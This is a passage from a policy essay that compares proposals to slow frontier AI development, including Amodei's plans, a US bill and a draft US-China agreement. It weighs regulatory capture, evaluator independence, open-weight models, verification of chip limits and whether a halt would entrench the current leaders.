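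| Sanders and Casar bill | Companies under American law | Limit | No, only American voters |
| Draft international agreement | Every state, if possible | Limit, until states meet the conditions for lifting it | They may join, but two states govern at first |

Because conditions are easier to accept, governments and developers can come to treat them as permission. The American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions in 1983, and the government kept the deterrent but neglected the conditions. A developer that has completed its risk assessment and given its evaluators access may likewise feel entitled to proceed, even if the evaluators are worried. Amodei's November plan guards against this better than his September one because it would let the government block a training run.

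Limits do not depend on the developer's good judgment, but somebody has to decide when to lift them. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have reliably solved control problems for several years, among other conditions. Governments could always disagree about whether such a standard had been met, depending on whether they wanted to restart or feared that a rival would restart first.

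### Who should set the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", accusing the industry of shaping the rules in its own favor (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, so a costly rule may protect the firms it is meant to restrain. The charge applies better to the paperwork in Amodei's plan than to the waiting period. A company has to wait only after it builds a much stronger model, so the wait slows the leader most. But a follower that catches up faces the same delay, which may help the leader stay ahead.

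Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related criticism, but he wants the government to restrain the industry more. He does not want Amodei to design the restraints. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and not worried enough to postpone the sale. In his view, Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

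Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator at an AI lab might earn a fifth of what the lab's employees earn and hope to be hired there. If the lab pays evaluators more, they depend on the company they are examining, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended on Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

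Amodei accepted part of Karpf's September criticism when he proposed a law in November, since a company could not simply send home an evaluator required by law. The law would still have to settle who hires and pays the evaluators. It would help to pay them from public funds and bar them from joining the lab for some years afterward. Karpf also notes, citing the former regulator Lina Khan, that the Federal Trade Commission could be tougher on the industry under existing law.

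The proposed limits may still be right even if the companies asking for them stand to gain. A pollution law can make a river cleaner even if the factory owner who asked for it hoped to ruin a dirtier competitor. Legislators should therefore treat the industry's warnings as evidence but write the rules themselves, with help from people who have no financial stake in the outcome.

### Whether slowing down helps China

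Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not suit rules requiring owners to be able to withdraw a faulty model. China already leads in these models, and people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy expects China to gain influence over the developing countries that rely on such models.

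Leavy's point about open models matters to non-participants too. A developer in Nairobi can use a free model without asking Washington or Beijing, and a rule that ended such releases would take away one of poorer countries' clearest gains from AI. But once an open model is released, nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The rules could treat the few open models powerful enough to cause a disaster differently from ordinary ones, which provide most of the advantage Leavy describes.

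The fear that China would use a slowdown to get ahead is a stronger objection to measures that bind only Americans, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, than to the proposals that include China. Xi has called repeatedly for coordination on AI safety, most recently in Shenzhen, while Trump has rejected global rules. Public statements are easy to make, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the one ahead to wait. Still, Washington could test Beijing's sincerity by offering a deal that would require China to slow down too.

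### Checking that everyone complies

Any such offer depends on verification. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary declarations by chip owners. They want inspectors to have physical access at first, because devices built into the chips to report their use are not yet reliable. To verify the research ban, they rely on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview those people and protect anyone who reported a violation.

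A strict limit is easier to check than a moderate one. An inspector can see whether a building full of chips is training a huge new model, but would have much more trouble seeing whether a company is waiting 90 days after finishing a model before letting it help with research, since the same chips run in the same building either way. Evaluators inside the company could tell, but neither China nor the United States is likely to admit the other's evaluators to its labs. The moderate proposals are therefore harder to extend across borders, though they are more acceptable inside a country.

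Tracking AI chips and researchers also gives governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control it. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research. That comparison is reassuring only where courts and a free press can expose abuses, which is a concern because China's government would be one of the two in charge of the agreement.

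### Locking in a lead

If the leaders write the limits, they may set them just above their own position. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft agreement would favor those who acted early. It would prohibit new training above the limit but let people keep using existing models that exceed it. The owners of those models would face no new competitors during the halt. Countries that had never built such a model, perhaps because they thought it unwise, would lose the right to build one.

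Scher and colleagues have a different view of who would lose from a halt. They list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, since the United States would give up the chance to move further ahead. Both complaints have merit, because the leaders lose the most from a halt if the alternative is continuing the race, but benefit from it if the alternative is letting everybody catch up first.

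A deadline, which the nuclear bargain lacked, could make an AI freeze fairer. The agreement could expire after a fixed term unless most members renewed it, which would give states without frontier companies some power over the states that have them. It could also guarantee those without access to the most useful existing models. Neither measure would make the leading states give up their position, but they would have to defend it at each renewal vote.

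### The five questions

Slowing down is the safer course that governments in the earlier cases mostly declined to try. But it can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long halt would leave other families in the same position. Governments can limit that harm by starting with the incident channel and shared testing methods, and moving to stricter measures as they learn to verify them. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their agreement in stages.

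An incident channel reduces the risk from AI slightly, whatever a rival does. A pause by one country reduces it for as long as that country keeps its lead, and perhaps not at all if a more reckless developer then takes over. A verified halt by everyone would reduce it most, but would add the dangers of a secret project and a war over enforcement.

The burdens and benefits fall differently here than they did in the Marshall Islands. Companies and their investors would give up some of their expected profits, while everyone would be protected. Patients would wait longer for new treatments, and developers in poor countries would also be worse off if the rules ended free access to capable models.

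Few of the people affected have agreed to these proposals. The Manchester Compact would consult the most governments, but most states would still have no seat of their own. Lack of consent is a weaker objection to restraint than it was to the tests or the race, because a state does not need foreigners' permission to stop endangering them. The objection becomes strong again once the leaders start telling other countries what they may build.

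A government can end a 90-day wait or repeal a mistaken ban, but nobody can take back a model that has escaped. The incident channel doesn't require either government to pay for damage its companies' models do abroad. For now, the American government is best placed to slow the leading companies. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.
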